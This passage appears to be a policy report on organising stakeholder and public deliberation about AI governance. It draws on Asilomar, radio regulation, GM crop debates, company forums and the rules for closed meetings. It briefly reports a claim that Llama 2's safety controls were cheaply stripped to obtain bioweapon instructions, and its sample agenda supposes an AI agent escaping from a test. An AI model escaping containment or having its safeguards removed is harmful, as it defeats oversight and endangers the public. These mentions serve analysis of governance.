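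The agenda also left out money. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. Only a few delegates had heard about it.

The conference replaced the pause with precautions that depended on how risky an experiment seemed, and in 1976 the NIH turned these into detailed guidelines. The guidelines bound NIH-funded researchers but not private companies. In early 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results for weeks after they discovered the breach. Genentech, founded in 1976 to commercialise recombinant DNA, avoided the rules by making an insulin gene artificially. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978. The Soviet Union had started using recombinant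 DNA to develop weapons before the conference.

Historians disagree about whether Asilomar was a success. Its admirers point out that scientists had never before volunteered to halt experiments in a new field. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* notes that Asilomar's safety protocols are still in force in the United States and have influenced rules worldwide. Critics whom Yi cites, such as Sheldon Krimsky and Benjamin Hurlbut, object that the delegates reduced a social question to a technical one and shut out the people it would affect. Yi complains that the pause did nothing about the commercial motives that soon dominated the field.

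Cobb suggests that the guest list may also have affected whether the delegates could agree. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist who accepted a place on the organising committee but never took part, seems to have opposed restrictions on research in principle. If he had come, the delegates might not have reached the consensus for which Asilomar is famous.

The Asilomar organisers wanted quick agreement on laboratory precautions, and the conference did well at that. It is a poor model for deciding what a technology is for or who should own it, because the organisers excluded those questions.

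The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. Most American delegates needed NIH grants, so a single agency could make the precautions a condition of funding. No funder has that much power over the AI companies. The commercial stakes were also much smaller. Genentech began its insulin work with $100,000 of venture capital, while Anthropic's commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

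### The National Radio Conferences: industry and government

In 1922, Herbert Hoover, the US commerce secretary, had to license radio stations under a 1912 law that gave him almost no grounds for refusing one. The number of broadcasters grew from about 30 at the start of the year to more than 500 a year later, and their signals interfered with each other.

Hoover's department hosted four conferences in Washington between 1922 and 1925. He invited government departments, engineers, amateur operators and the large companies to the first, and companies including AT&T, General Electric and Westinghouse sent representatives. About 400 delegates attended the fourth. Listeners were by far the largest group with an interest in the outcome, but they had little organised presence.

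The delegates discussed who should transmit on which wavelength, at what power and when. They mostly assumed that private owners would run the stations, so they never seriously considered public ownership, which Britain adopted for the BBC in 1927.

Broadcasters followed Hoover's wavelength plan mostly voluntarily until Zenith, a Chicago manufacturer, moved its station to a wavelength reserved for Canada. A federal court ruled in 1926 that Hoover had no power to stop it. Other stations then changed wavelengths or raised their power, and about 200 new ones went on the air within months. In February 1927, Congress passed the Radio Act, which created a Federal Radio Commission to grant licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a standard close to one the fourth conference had recommended.

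The commission's reallocation of 1928 gave the best channels to large commercial stations, and many university stations lost airtime or closed. The economist Thomas Hazlett has argued that this was intended. He says the courts were already starting to recognise property rights in wavelengths, and the big broadcasters wanted licensing to protect them from newcomers. The more traditional view is that only a regulator could have ended the interference. Both explanations could be partly right, since the interference was real and the companies that helped design the solution benefited greatly from it.

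Radio companies had an unusually strong reason to want regulation because their own product did not work without it, whereas an AI company's model still works when a rival's model harms someone. The Zenith episode is closer to the present argument over pace. In that case, a voluntary arrangement lasted only until one company saw an advantage in breaking it, and nobody had the authority to stop that company.

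### "GM Nation?": asking the public late

In 2003 the British government asked the public whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. The government funded the debate, doubling its original budget of £250,000, and an independent board ran it. By then, companies such as Monsanto and Bayer had spent years developing the crops, and farm trials were nearly complete.

The board began with workshops in which ordinary people said what they wanted to discuss. It then opened the debate to everyone, through about 675 public meetings and a website. People returned nearly 37,000 questionnaires, and 54% of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. More than nine in ten agreed that profit was driving the technology more than the public interest was.

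Anyone could attend, so those figures describe people who cared enough to come. The board knew this and also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject. They met in small groups, spent two weeks reading about it and met again. They saw more possible benefits than people at the open meetings did, especially for medicine and poor countries, but became more worried about the risks as they learned more. An independent evaluation team surveyed a representative sample and found that about 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and many were undecided, so the public was uneasy but less hostile than the questionnaires implied.

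The debate also had less power than its title suggested. European law allowed governments to refuse a crop only on evidence of harm to health or the environment, so widespread dislike of corporate control was not legal grounds for refusal. The results of the farm trials, the most relevant new evidence, came out a few weeks after the board published its report.

In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and approved one type of GM maize, with conditions. Its owner, Bayer, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions made the crop uneconomic. Opponents of GM crops got most of what they wanted in practice, but it is hard to credit the debate with that, because supermarkets had already been removing GM ingredients for several years.

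Consulting people after companies have invested is a problem for AI too, and probably a worse one than for GM food. British shoppers could avoid GM food, and a field of maize stays in one country. About 60% of the people who joined Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots had already used ChatGPT or something similar. A national debate about whether to allow chatbots would have come too late for them, though a debate about more capable systems might still be in time.

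### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up to advise it, developed a method in 1987 that gives a small panel of citizens much more control over the questions.

1. The board chooses a subject on which parliament is likely to have to decide.
2. It invites volunteers, in later years by writing to a random sample of adults, and asks them for a short letter about themselves. It picks about 14 people who differ in age, education, occupation and region and have no special knowledge of the subject.
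3. The panel spends two weekends learning the basics. The members write the questions that they want answered and help to choose the experts.
4. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answer these questions and the panel cross-examines them.
5. The panel retires, often for most of a night, to write a report on which its members can agree.
6. The experts may correct errors of fact but not change the conclusions. The board sends the report to parliament.

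The first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, advised against public funding for the genetic engineering of animals. Parliament left such work out of its first biotechnology research programme, though politicians may have had other reasons. The panel reported while that decision was still open, whereas companies had largely decided on their investments by the time the "GM Nation?" board reported.

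Fourteen people who wrote letters asking to take part are not a representative sample of the Danish population, and the pressure to agree can hide a minority's view. The method is better for finding arguments and neglected questions than for measuring opinion.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure what a whole population would think if it had the time and information to consider a question properly. Participants do not have to agree.

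A polling company surveys a representative sample and asks who would be willing to attend an event. Organisers invite some of those who are willing and keep the others as a control group, which answers the same surveys but does not take part. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee has checked these materials for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, agree on questions and put them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants take the survey again.

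The control group matters because opinions can change for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news that week. The effect of taking part is

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

For example, if participants' average support for a proposal rises from 5.0 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale while the control group's rises from 5.0 to 5.5, the event accounts for 0.7 points of the 1.2-point rise.

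### The AI companies' own forums

By late 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had all experimented with public input. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), which proposes a common scale for judging such efforts, calls these first steps "clearly imperfect". Meta has used deliberative polls the most. It ran one with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab every year from 2022 to 2025, and three of the four were about AI.

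| Forum | Participants | Share who saw AI as having a positive impact, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | From 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States; from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain |
| AI agents, October 2024 | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | From 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria; from 62.7% to 63.8% in South Africa |
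| AI glasses and other wearables, November 2025 | 319 in the United States | From 38.2% to 47.2% |

Fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed for the 2023 forum took part. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people who had already signed up to answer its surveys. Some 5,500 were interested in the event, 3,974 were invited and 1,545 took part. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, weighted the participants' answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education and concluded that the results apply to each country's general population. That conclusion holds only if people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots think like people with the same characteristics who are not.

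Participants rated 38 proposals. In the United States, only four ratings changed by significantly more than the control group's, and chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5% threshold. The largest change was a 0.6-point drop, on a ten-point scale, in support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Spain had eleven significant shifts, which is better evidence that discussion changed minds. Chang and colleagues point out that it is also useful to know which opinions survive the opposing arguments.

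Opinions changed more in the 2025 forum, though its results do not subtract changes in the control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that opposition to glasses that automatically choose when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, while support for leaving the user in control rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Some apparent shifts only reflected undecided people forming an opinion. For example, support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, but the share with no opinion fell by about as much and the average rating hardly moved. At the end, only 13.4% of participants could say what kind of data language models use. One in five agreed that the AI-moderated online platform sometimes tried to influence the group.

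Forum results can also go out of date quickly. Taking part in a forum made Americans 9 points more positive about AI in 2025, but the share who were positive beforehand was nearly 12 points lower than in 2023.

Other companies have since joined. In November 2025 Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in an "industry-wide" poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, civil society groups and academics vetted the briefing materials. Participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial ones, but less wary if the user had to approve the final step. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

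### What the sponsors did with the results

Before the 2023 forum, Meta promised only that the public's principles "could then help inform our systems" (*Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, 2023). Meta published the results, and Broxmeyer said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that this would let other companies, researchers and governments benefit from them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted but names no product or policy that the company changed as a result. Meta may have made changes without announcing them, but outsiders cannot tell whether the forum made a difference, because many of the findings, such as a preference for approving an agent's final step, would have been sensible product design anyway.

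Anthropic went further in 2023, though with less deliberation. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles it uses to train its models. Participants proposed statements online and voted on one another's but did not meet to discuss them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that a constitution affects only part of a model's training. A constitution also doesn't affect when the company releases a model or to whom it sells it.

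### Deliberation outside the companies

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Even a perfect random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado results could reliably show only a large majority.

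Citizens' assemblies usually meet for longer than deliberative polls and write recommendations. In Canada, a forum for people aged 17 to 23 produced recommendations on AI in 2025, and the organisers put them on a website on 8 December for any Canadian to discuss. The website let more people consider the recommendations, but its visitors were self-selected, much like the people who attended the "GM Nation?" meetings. Mila and CIFAR, two research institutes with a large role in Canadian AI, helped pay for the project.

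At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Stanford's lab and the French organisation Missions Publiques launched a coalition that hopes to bring together more than 10,000 people around the world. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* offers five designs, including an independent global assembly and a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports. Such a review would be cheaper and could feed into meetings that governments already attend, but the governments would have set the agenda beforehand.

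### Signs that the selection has failed

A sponsor that picks the participants can get the answer it wants without telling anyone what to say. Meta avoided the most direct form of this by leaving recruitment to YouGov and most of the design to Stanford, but it chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. That makes sense for a company that wants to know its customers, but what it builds may also affect people in other countries. An organiser can limit a sponsor's influence by publishing who chose the participants and by what rule, and by having someone other than the sponsor choose replacements for those who drop out.

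Investors are often present only through the companies they own. The six companies in the industry-wide forum all build or use AI products, and none came as an investor. If an executive tells a meeting that investors would never accept a six-month delay, nobody there can contradict this. A pension fund with shares in the whole market might well accept it, while a cloud company waiting for customers to pay for rented computing might not. A fund that owns shares in ten companies can also be represented indirectly ten times, or not at all if the executives ignore it. It is better to invite a few funders of different kinds in their own right and have them declare what they own.

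The hardest failure to spot is a question that assumes the answer to a more basic one. The wearables forum asked who should control AI glasses and when they should record, but not whether Meta should sell glasses that can record strangers at all. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announced an invitation-only symposium in July 2026 that asked industry leaders and researchers for ways to overcome "challenges and obstacles for AI adoption". The organisers also welcomed papers on risks, but anyone who thought slower adoption might be good would have had to dispute the symposium's framing.

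Narrow questions are fine when a company wants advice on a product, but not when it presents the answers as public consent to the technology. Before agreeing to take part, a participant can ask whether "no" or "not yet" is a possible answer, and who would have to act on it.

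## Deciding what to discuss in private and what in public

People speak differently depending on who can hear them, so after choosing the participants, an organiser must decide which parts of the discussion outsiders may follow. An executive might tell a closed meeting that a safety test had failed, but would probably not say so in front of customers, rivals and lawyers who might sue. But in public, the executive would have to defend the company's plans with reasons that outsiders could accept and check.

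### How an audience changes an argument

The political theorist Jon Elster compared two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The American convention of 1787 met in Philadelphia behind closed doors, while the French assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated before public galleries. James Madison, a delegate to the American convention, later said that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stick to their first opinions. Secrecy let them change their minds, but it also suited hard bargaining, such as the deal that protected the slave trade for twenty years. The French speakers had to appeal to the common good and also competed for applause.

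Elster thought that publicity could improve even an insincere argument, an effect he called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Suppose a cloud company wants a safety rule to exempt its own huge data centres. It can't say in public that the exemption would be profitable, so it argues that large sites have better security. It then has to accept the same exemption for a rival's large sites, and someone may ask it to prove that large sites are more secure. As a result, the company gets less than it wanted, though its motives are still selfish.

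The political theorist Simone Chambers argued in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that private and public discussion can both go wrong. People talking in private may settle on reasons that satisfy only those present, while people talking in public may flatter the audience and repeat slogans. Openness can therefore make an argument both more public-spirited and shallower.

The political scientist David Stasavage used game theory to explain the posturing. In an invented example, union members think there is a 20% chance that their delegate secretly works for an AI company. A disloyal delegate always backs the company's plan, while a loyal one backs it only when the evidence is good, which is half the time. The members cannot judge the evidence themselves. If they see the delegate back the plan, their estimate of the chance of disloyalty rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. A loyal delegate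 who wants to keep the job may therefore oppose even a good plan. In private, a loyal delegate can follow the evidence, but the members cannot see how the delegate acts and so lose a way to detect disloyalty.

### Tests on lobbyists and central bankers

Daniel Naurin tested the idea that publicity makes people argue for the common good by studying business lobbyists, who are presumably the most self-interested people in politics. For *Deliberation behind closed doors* (Naurin, 2007), he asked lobbying consultants in Stockholm and Brussels how they would act in various scenarios, and compared their answers with a sample of previously confidential lobbying letters. The Swedish and EU settings differed in how much outsiders could see.

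Deliberative theory predicted that more openness would bring more public-spirited arguments, while negotiation theory predicted that it would harden positions and make problem-solving worse. The results supported negotiation theory. An earlier paper on the research, *Why increasing transparency in the European Union will not make lobbyists behave* (Naurin, 2005), concluded that more openness would not improve lobbyists' conduct. A likely reason is that lobbyists' clients also read public statements and want to see their lobbyists fight for them.

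But even in their private letters, lobbyists had to give reasons that officials would accept. A later article on lobbying, *Self‐interest in new wrapping*, cites Naurin for the idea that a lobbyist's main job is to help an organisation "get dressed for politics".

Consultants may describe their own conduct too favourably, and letters do not record what lobbyists say in private conversations. The study also predates the AI companies. Still, it suggests that who takes part in a discussion matters more than whether it is public. An AI company's lobbyist has to appeal to the public interest even in private, because the official can refuse the request. Nobody in a closed meeting of companies and their investors needs to hear such reasons, so an organiser should invite someone who does.

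Members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee spoke differently in meetings after the committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts, even though publication would come five years later. Ellen Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, who used software to analyse the transcripts, also found more conformity, but found that less experienced members came better prepared. By their measure, the better preparation mattered more.

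### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with one other Democrat and two Republicans. More than 150 people took part. The first forum drew Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Over 60 senators attended.

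Schumer closed the forums to the press and the public. Senators at the first forum could submit written questions but not question the guests aloud. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to this. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away, saying the Senate should not take private advice from monopolists. Schumer's office published the guest lists and many of the guests' written statements, but no transcripts.

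The public therefore learned about the exchanges second-hand. Schumer told reporters that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. The Washington Post, citing people in the room, reported that the technology critic Tristan Harris said his team had cheaply stripped the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model and got instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find the information online. Senators needed to hear this kind of disagreement, but without a record, outside biologists could not check who was right.

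In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" in which they recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and left most of the lawmaking to committees. Civil society groups responded with a "shadow report" in which they accused the roadmap of favouring industry. That Congress ended without passing a general AI law. In 2025 the next Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes. The senators had raised that problem in their roadmap, but the act began as a separate bill.

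Open hearings in the same Congress did not produce a law either, so it would be unfair to blame secrecy for the lack of one. But open hearings leave a better record than a show of hands in private, because anyone can compare what a witness says at different times. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and told another hearing two years later that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

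### Investors' private message groups

In April 2025 Ben Smith, editor of the news site Semafor, described in *The group chats that changed America* a network of private Signal and WhatsApp groups whose members included technology investors, executives, writers and political activists. Marc Andreessen, who later helped fund Leading the Future, was among the most active members. He said people had moved to private chats because they felt unable to speak freely in public, and that public conversations would have been better.

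Some members later held public office. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. David Sacks, who became Trump's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, belonged to a group called Chatham House, created for debate between left and right. When Trump's tariffs divided its members in April 2025, Sacks called the group worthless and suggested starting another with "just smart people".

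This shows a weakness of informal secrecy. If people who lose patience leave and start a new group, the members of each group agree more and more, and outsiders don't know which arguments they have stopped hearing. Some members also had a reason to impress others, because a founder in a chat with investors may need their money.

Smith's reporting shows who had access to whom, but not that a group agreed on an AI policy or changed one, so it would be wrong to count the chats as a known success when estimating funders' influence. They do widen the range of the estimate, since an investor can suggest an idea to a future official in them without leaving a trace in a lobbying register.

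### The November 2026 dispute over human control

The dispute began in public on 22 October 2026, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would run companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people held this view because they thought it inevitable, whether or not they thought it good. He rejected the view and argued that its adherents had overestimated how fast AI would displace people, but conceded that he might be wrong if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors. On 18 November, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), labelled as his own opinion.

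The same day, Altman called a handover of control a "terrible idea" and said people in Silicon Valley were increasingly contemplating or advocating one (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". None of the three named Anthropic in these statements.

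On 25 November the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). In the article, unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it could do so safely. The article also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

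An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

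The report and the denial can both be true, because Axios's sources described some employees and some decisions, while Amodei denied a broader claim about himself. Neither his denial nor the spokesperson's statement establishes what the staff think. "Some employees" could mean ten people or a thousand, and Axios did not say how many it had spoken to. Anthropic could show how widely the views are held by surveying its staff anonymously and publishing the totals.

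*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay published two weeks earlier, includes a similar remark. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a superintelligence was not his preferred outcome but he saw no alternative. This supports Ball's description of resignation better than Axios's stronger claim about what should happen. Teslo did not name the man or his employer, so the remark is not evidence about Anthropic.

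Amodei's own record is easier to check. In February he said that when lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His reply did not address this remark, as The Straits Times points out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Mills adds that Amodei also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. These statements are consistent if safety-critical decisions count as tasks, but the line between performing a task and governing is hard to draw. A hospital manager would see an AI system that allocates intensive-care beds as performing a task, while a patient who doesn't get a bed might reasonably say that the system is governing people.

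Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans. Some AI leaders had told Axios privately that talk of a handover was feeding the public backlash against AI. An executive can sincerely favour human control and also want to avoid a backlash, but the public heard mostly about the first motive.

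Publicity helped by putting Amodei on record against AI governance and in favour of possible limits on AI that builds its own successors. It did less to improve the argument. The executives mostly argued about whether anyone wanted to give up free will, and hardly discussed which decisions a person must make. Amodei did not say where the limit on self-improving AI should be, either.

### Legal limits on a closed meeting

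In the United States, an organiser who wants to close a meeting has to consider at least three areas of law.

Antitrust law matters when competitors attend a meeting. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among AI companies to delay their next models could violate it, even if they had a good reason. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that an engineers' society could not defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would make buildings less safe. In 1969 the government sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. A court can infer an unwritten agreement from what rivals told each other and what they did next. But companies may jointly ask the government for a law that slows all of them. They can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would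 challenge a plan.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or a federal agency sets up or manages a group that includes outsiders in order to get its collective advice. The group then generally needs a charter, balanced membership, advance public notice, open meetings and minutes, though officials can close a session for reasons such as trade secrets or classified information. The act does not cover Congress, so Schumer could close his forums. It also leaves a large gap in the executive branch, because an appeals court ruled in 2005 that outsiders who attend such a group's meetings do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. The case concerned Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which had consulted industry privately in 2001.

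Securities law matters when investors attend private discussions. Under Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important unpublished information to investors or analysts who may trade on it must also give it to the public, at the same time if the disclosure is deliberate and promptly if it is accidental. Courts judge the importance of an uncertain event by its probability and the size of its effect. Most shareholders would want to know about a 10% chance of a delay that would cut a $1 trillion company's value by 20%, which is an expected loss of $20 billion. The rule has covered Anthropic since its listing but does not yet cover OpenAI. Insider trading law can apply to people who trade on what they hear from either company.

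| Check before closing the meeting | Usually safe | Get legal advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Do any participants compete? | Explaining past accidents; asking together for a law | Discussing prices, release dates or chip orders; promising one another to wait |
| Do federal officials want advice? | Guests give their individual views | The guests vote or draft a joint recommendation |
| Could anyone trade on what they hear? | Using published figures; getting a written promise of confidentiality | Mentioning an unannounced delay, contract or failed test |
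| Will anyone keep the messages? | Following the normal rules for keeping records | Using disappearing messages for company or government business |

### Options between open and closed

*Open procedures and public legitimacy* draws on the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between openness about the process and openness about the rationale. A group can keep its conversation private and still publish the facts and reasons behind its conclusions.

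- The Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it in 1927, lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. It makes exploratory talk easier. In a small group, though, the content can identify the speaker, especially if only one cloud company attends. The rule also doesn't satisfy Regulation FD, because participants remain free to use the information.
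- Delayed minutes protect a secret for as long as it matters. The Asilomar organisers did something similar by admitting journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. A delay of a few months may be enough to fix a software flaw, whereas five years would outlast several generations of AI models.
- Published attendance and positions show who had access and what they wanted. Schumer's forums offered much of this. But people find it hard to abandon a position they have already published, so the organiser should collect positions beforehand and publish them with the final ones.
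- Closed evidence with open conclusions works for trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Courts sometimes hear evidence in private and publish a judgment. Outsiders then have to trust whoever saw the evidence, so the group needs members with no stake in the company, and its conclusions should include any dissent.

### A sample agenda

Suppose an organiser brings together five competing AI companies, some of them publicly listed, with a cloud supplier, a pension fund, a union, an independent evaluator and two officials from the Commerce Department. The agenda has five items.

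| Item | Setting | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| How an AI agent escaped from a test | Closed, with security staff, the evaluator and the officials | The cause, the damage and the repairs, within 90 days |
| What a six-month delay would cost | Companies send estimates separately to an independent accountant | The average and the method |
| How long to wait before using a new model for AI research | Open, with each company answering for itself | A recording and each company's written position |
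| Which decisions a person must always make | One hour under the Chatham House Rule, then an open session | The guest list, and final positions with reasons |
| What to recommend to the Commerce Department | Open, under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | Papers, minutes and dissents |

The first item contains details that could help someone repeat the attack. The evaluator should decide when they are safe to publish, because the company has a reason to keep an embarrassing mistake secret. A summary should be published within ninety days, even if some of the code has to stay private longer.

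Publishing the average estimated cost of a delay protects each company's figure only if enough companies contribute. If two companies submitted costs of $4 billion and $10 billion, the published average of $7 billion would let each work out the other's figure. With five companies, each would learn only the total for the other four. American antitrust agencies once treated some exchanges of health-care data as safe if at least five providers contributed, the data were more than three months old and a third party handled them. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. Forecasts of a future delay are also more sensitive than old prices, so lawyers should approve the method before companies submit their figures.

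A closed meeting would be most tempting and most dangerous for the third item. Anthropic has already published its 14-day rule, and a rival could announce a longer wait in the open session. The companies should not negotiate a common figure in private. If they want one, they can ask Congress or a regulator to set it. A listed company that plans to announce something new should also release it to the whole market, because speaking at an open session may not count as public disclosure.

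The fourth item involves few secrets but a lot of posturing, as the November dispute showed. In a private hour, an executive could admit that a slogan about human control doesn't settle who should allocate hospital beds, and the union could say which kinds of automation its members might welcome. In the open session, each participant would then have to say whether an AI system may make a particular decision alone and who could overrule it.

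The last item needs the most preparation. The officials would have to arrange a charter and balanced membership, and publish a notice of the meeting, normally at least 15 days ahead. They could avoid most of this by asking each guest for an individual opinion, but then they could not present the result as the group's advice.

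## Choosing an institution to host the discussion

The institution that hosts a meeting like the one in the sample agenda usually chooses the guests, keeps the record and decides what happens to the conclusions. Discussion of the same five items would therefore go very differently at a UN conference, a congressional hearing and an industry association meeting.

An organiser can approach several existing institutions instead of creating a new one. Governments run the international AI summits, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel, and direct talks between the United States and China. The leading AI companies run the Frontier Model Forum and belong to the Partnership on AI alongside universities and nonprofits. Legislatures hold hearings, and some investors jointly question companies. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) deals with free expression and privacy online,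 and its board includes representatives of investors, companies, academia and civil society. Two internet bodies are useful for comparison. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) can only host discussions, while ICANN controls the internet's domain name system.

| Host | Who has a seat | Do investors have their own seat? | Who pays | What it publishes | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
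| AI summits | Governments, and guests of the host country | No | Mostly the host country | Declarations | Nothing binding |
| UN Dialogue | All 193 member states; others may register | No | The UN and its donors | Statements and summaries | Nothing binding |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No | The UN and its donors | An annual report | Its own findings |
| US–China talks | Officials of both countries | No | Both governments | Very little | What both governments accept |
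| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | No | Its members, plus donors for research | Technical reports | Its members' joint practices |
| Partnership on AI | Companies, nonprofits, universities, media | No | Companies and foundations | Guidance | Voluntary practices |
| US Congress | Elected members; witnesses attend | Only as witnesses | Taxpayers | Hearings, bills and votes | Laws, budgets and subpoenas |
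| Joint investor groups | Investors | Yes | Investors and foundations | Letters and some results | How members use their own votes |
| GNI | Six companies, three nonprofits, two academics, one investor, a chair | Yes, one of 13 | Mostly companies | Combined assessment results | Whether members keep its principles |
| IGF | Anyone may attend | No | Host countries and donors | Recordings and summaries | Nothing |
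| ICANN | Directors from the domain industry, technical groups and users | No | Fees on domain names | Budgets and board decisions | Who runs domains such as .org |

Investors have their own seats only at GNI and in the groups they run themselves, and neither can order an AI company to do anything. Congress and ICANN have more power but reserve no seats for investors.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum as developers, but each has also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI or both. Membership gives them a way to protect those investments, even though they weren't invited as investors. A pension fund that owns shares in the same companies can't join this way.

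The companies also fund much of the scrutiny they receive, because all three bodies that bring them together with critics or rivals depend on their money. Hosts that hear the most sensitive information tend to publish the least of it. Congress publishes far more of what it hears, but its witnesses have usually rehearsed their testimony.

### The AI summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each host government chose its own theme. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, describes a shift from safety at Bletchley to investment in Paris and the priorities of developing countries in New Delhi. As a result, a company might not be asked at one summit about a promise it made at the previous one.

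The most durable result of the summit series is a network of government institutes that evaluate advanced models. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form it in Seoul, and Tech Policy Press calls it one of the most tangible innovations of the series. The summit declarations have done less. Fifty-eight countries endorsed the Paris statement, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, but the United States and Britain did not. Without the United States, the statement lacked the support of the government with the most power over the leading companies.

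Investors were prominent in Paris, mainly through announcements of new funding. President Macron announced about €109 billion of private investment in French AI, including money from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. A government that is trying to attract investors is unlikely to question them sharply at the same event.

France went further in June 2026, when it hosted the G7 group of rich democracies and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call this unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but it is unclear whether the lunch changed any of them.

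Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government expects to spend nearly six million francs and says that sponsors must have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). That budget is roughly what Anthropic earned in an hour in the third quarter of 2026. A rich country could easily pay for the whole summit itself and refuse sponsors, which would prevent their influence more reliably than promising to limit it.

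### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

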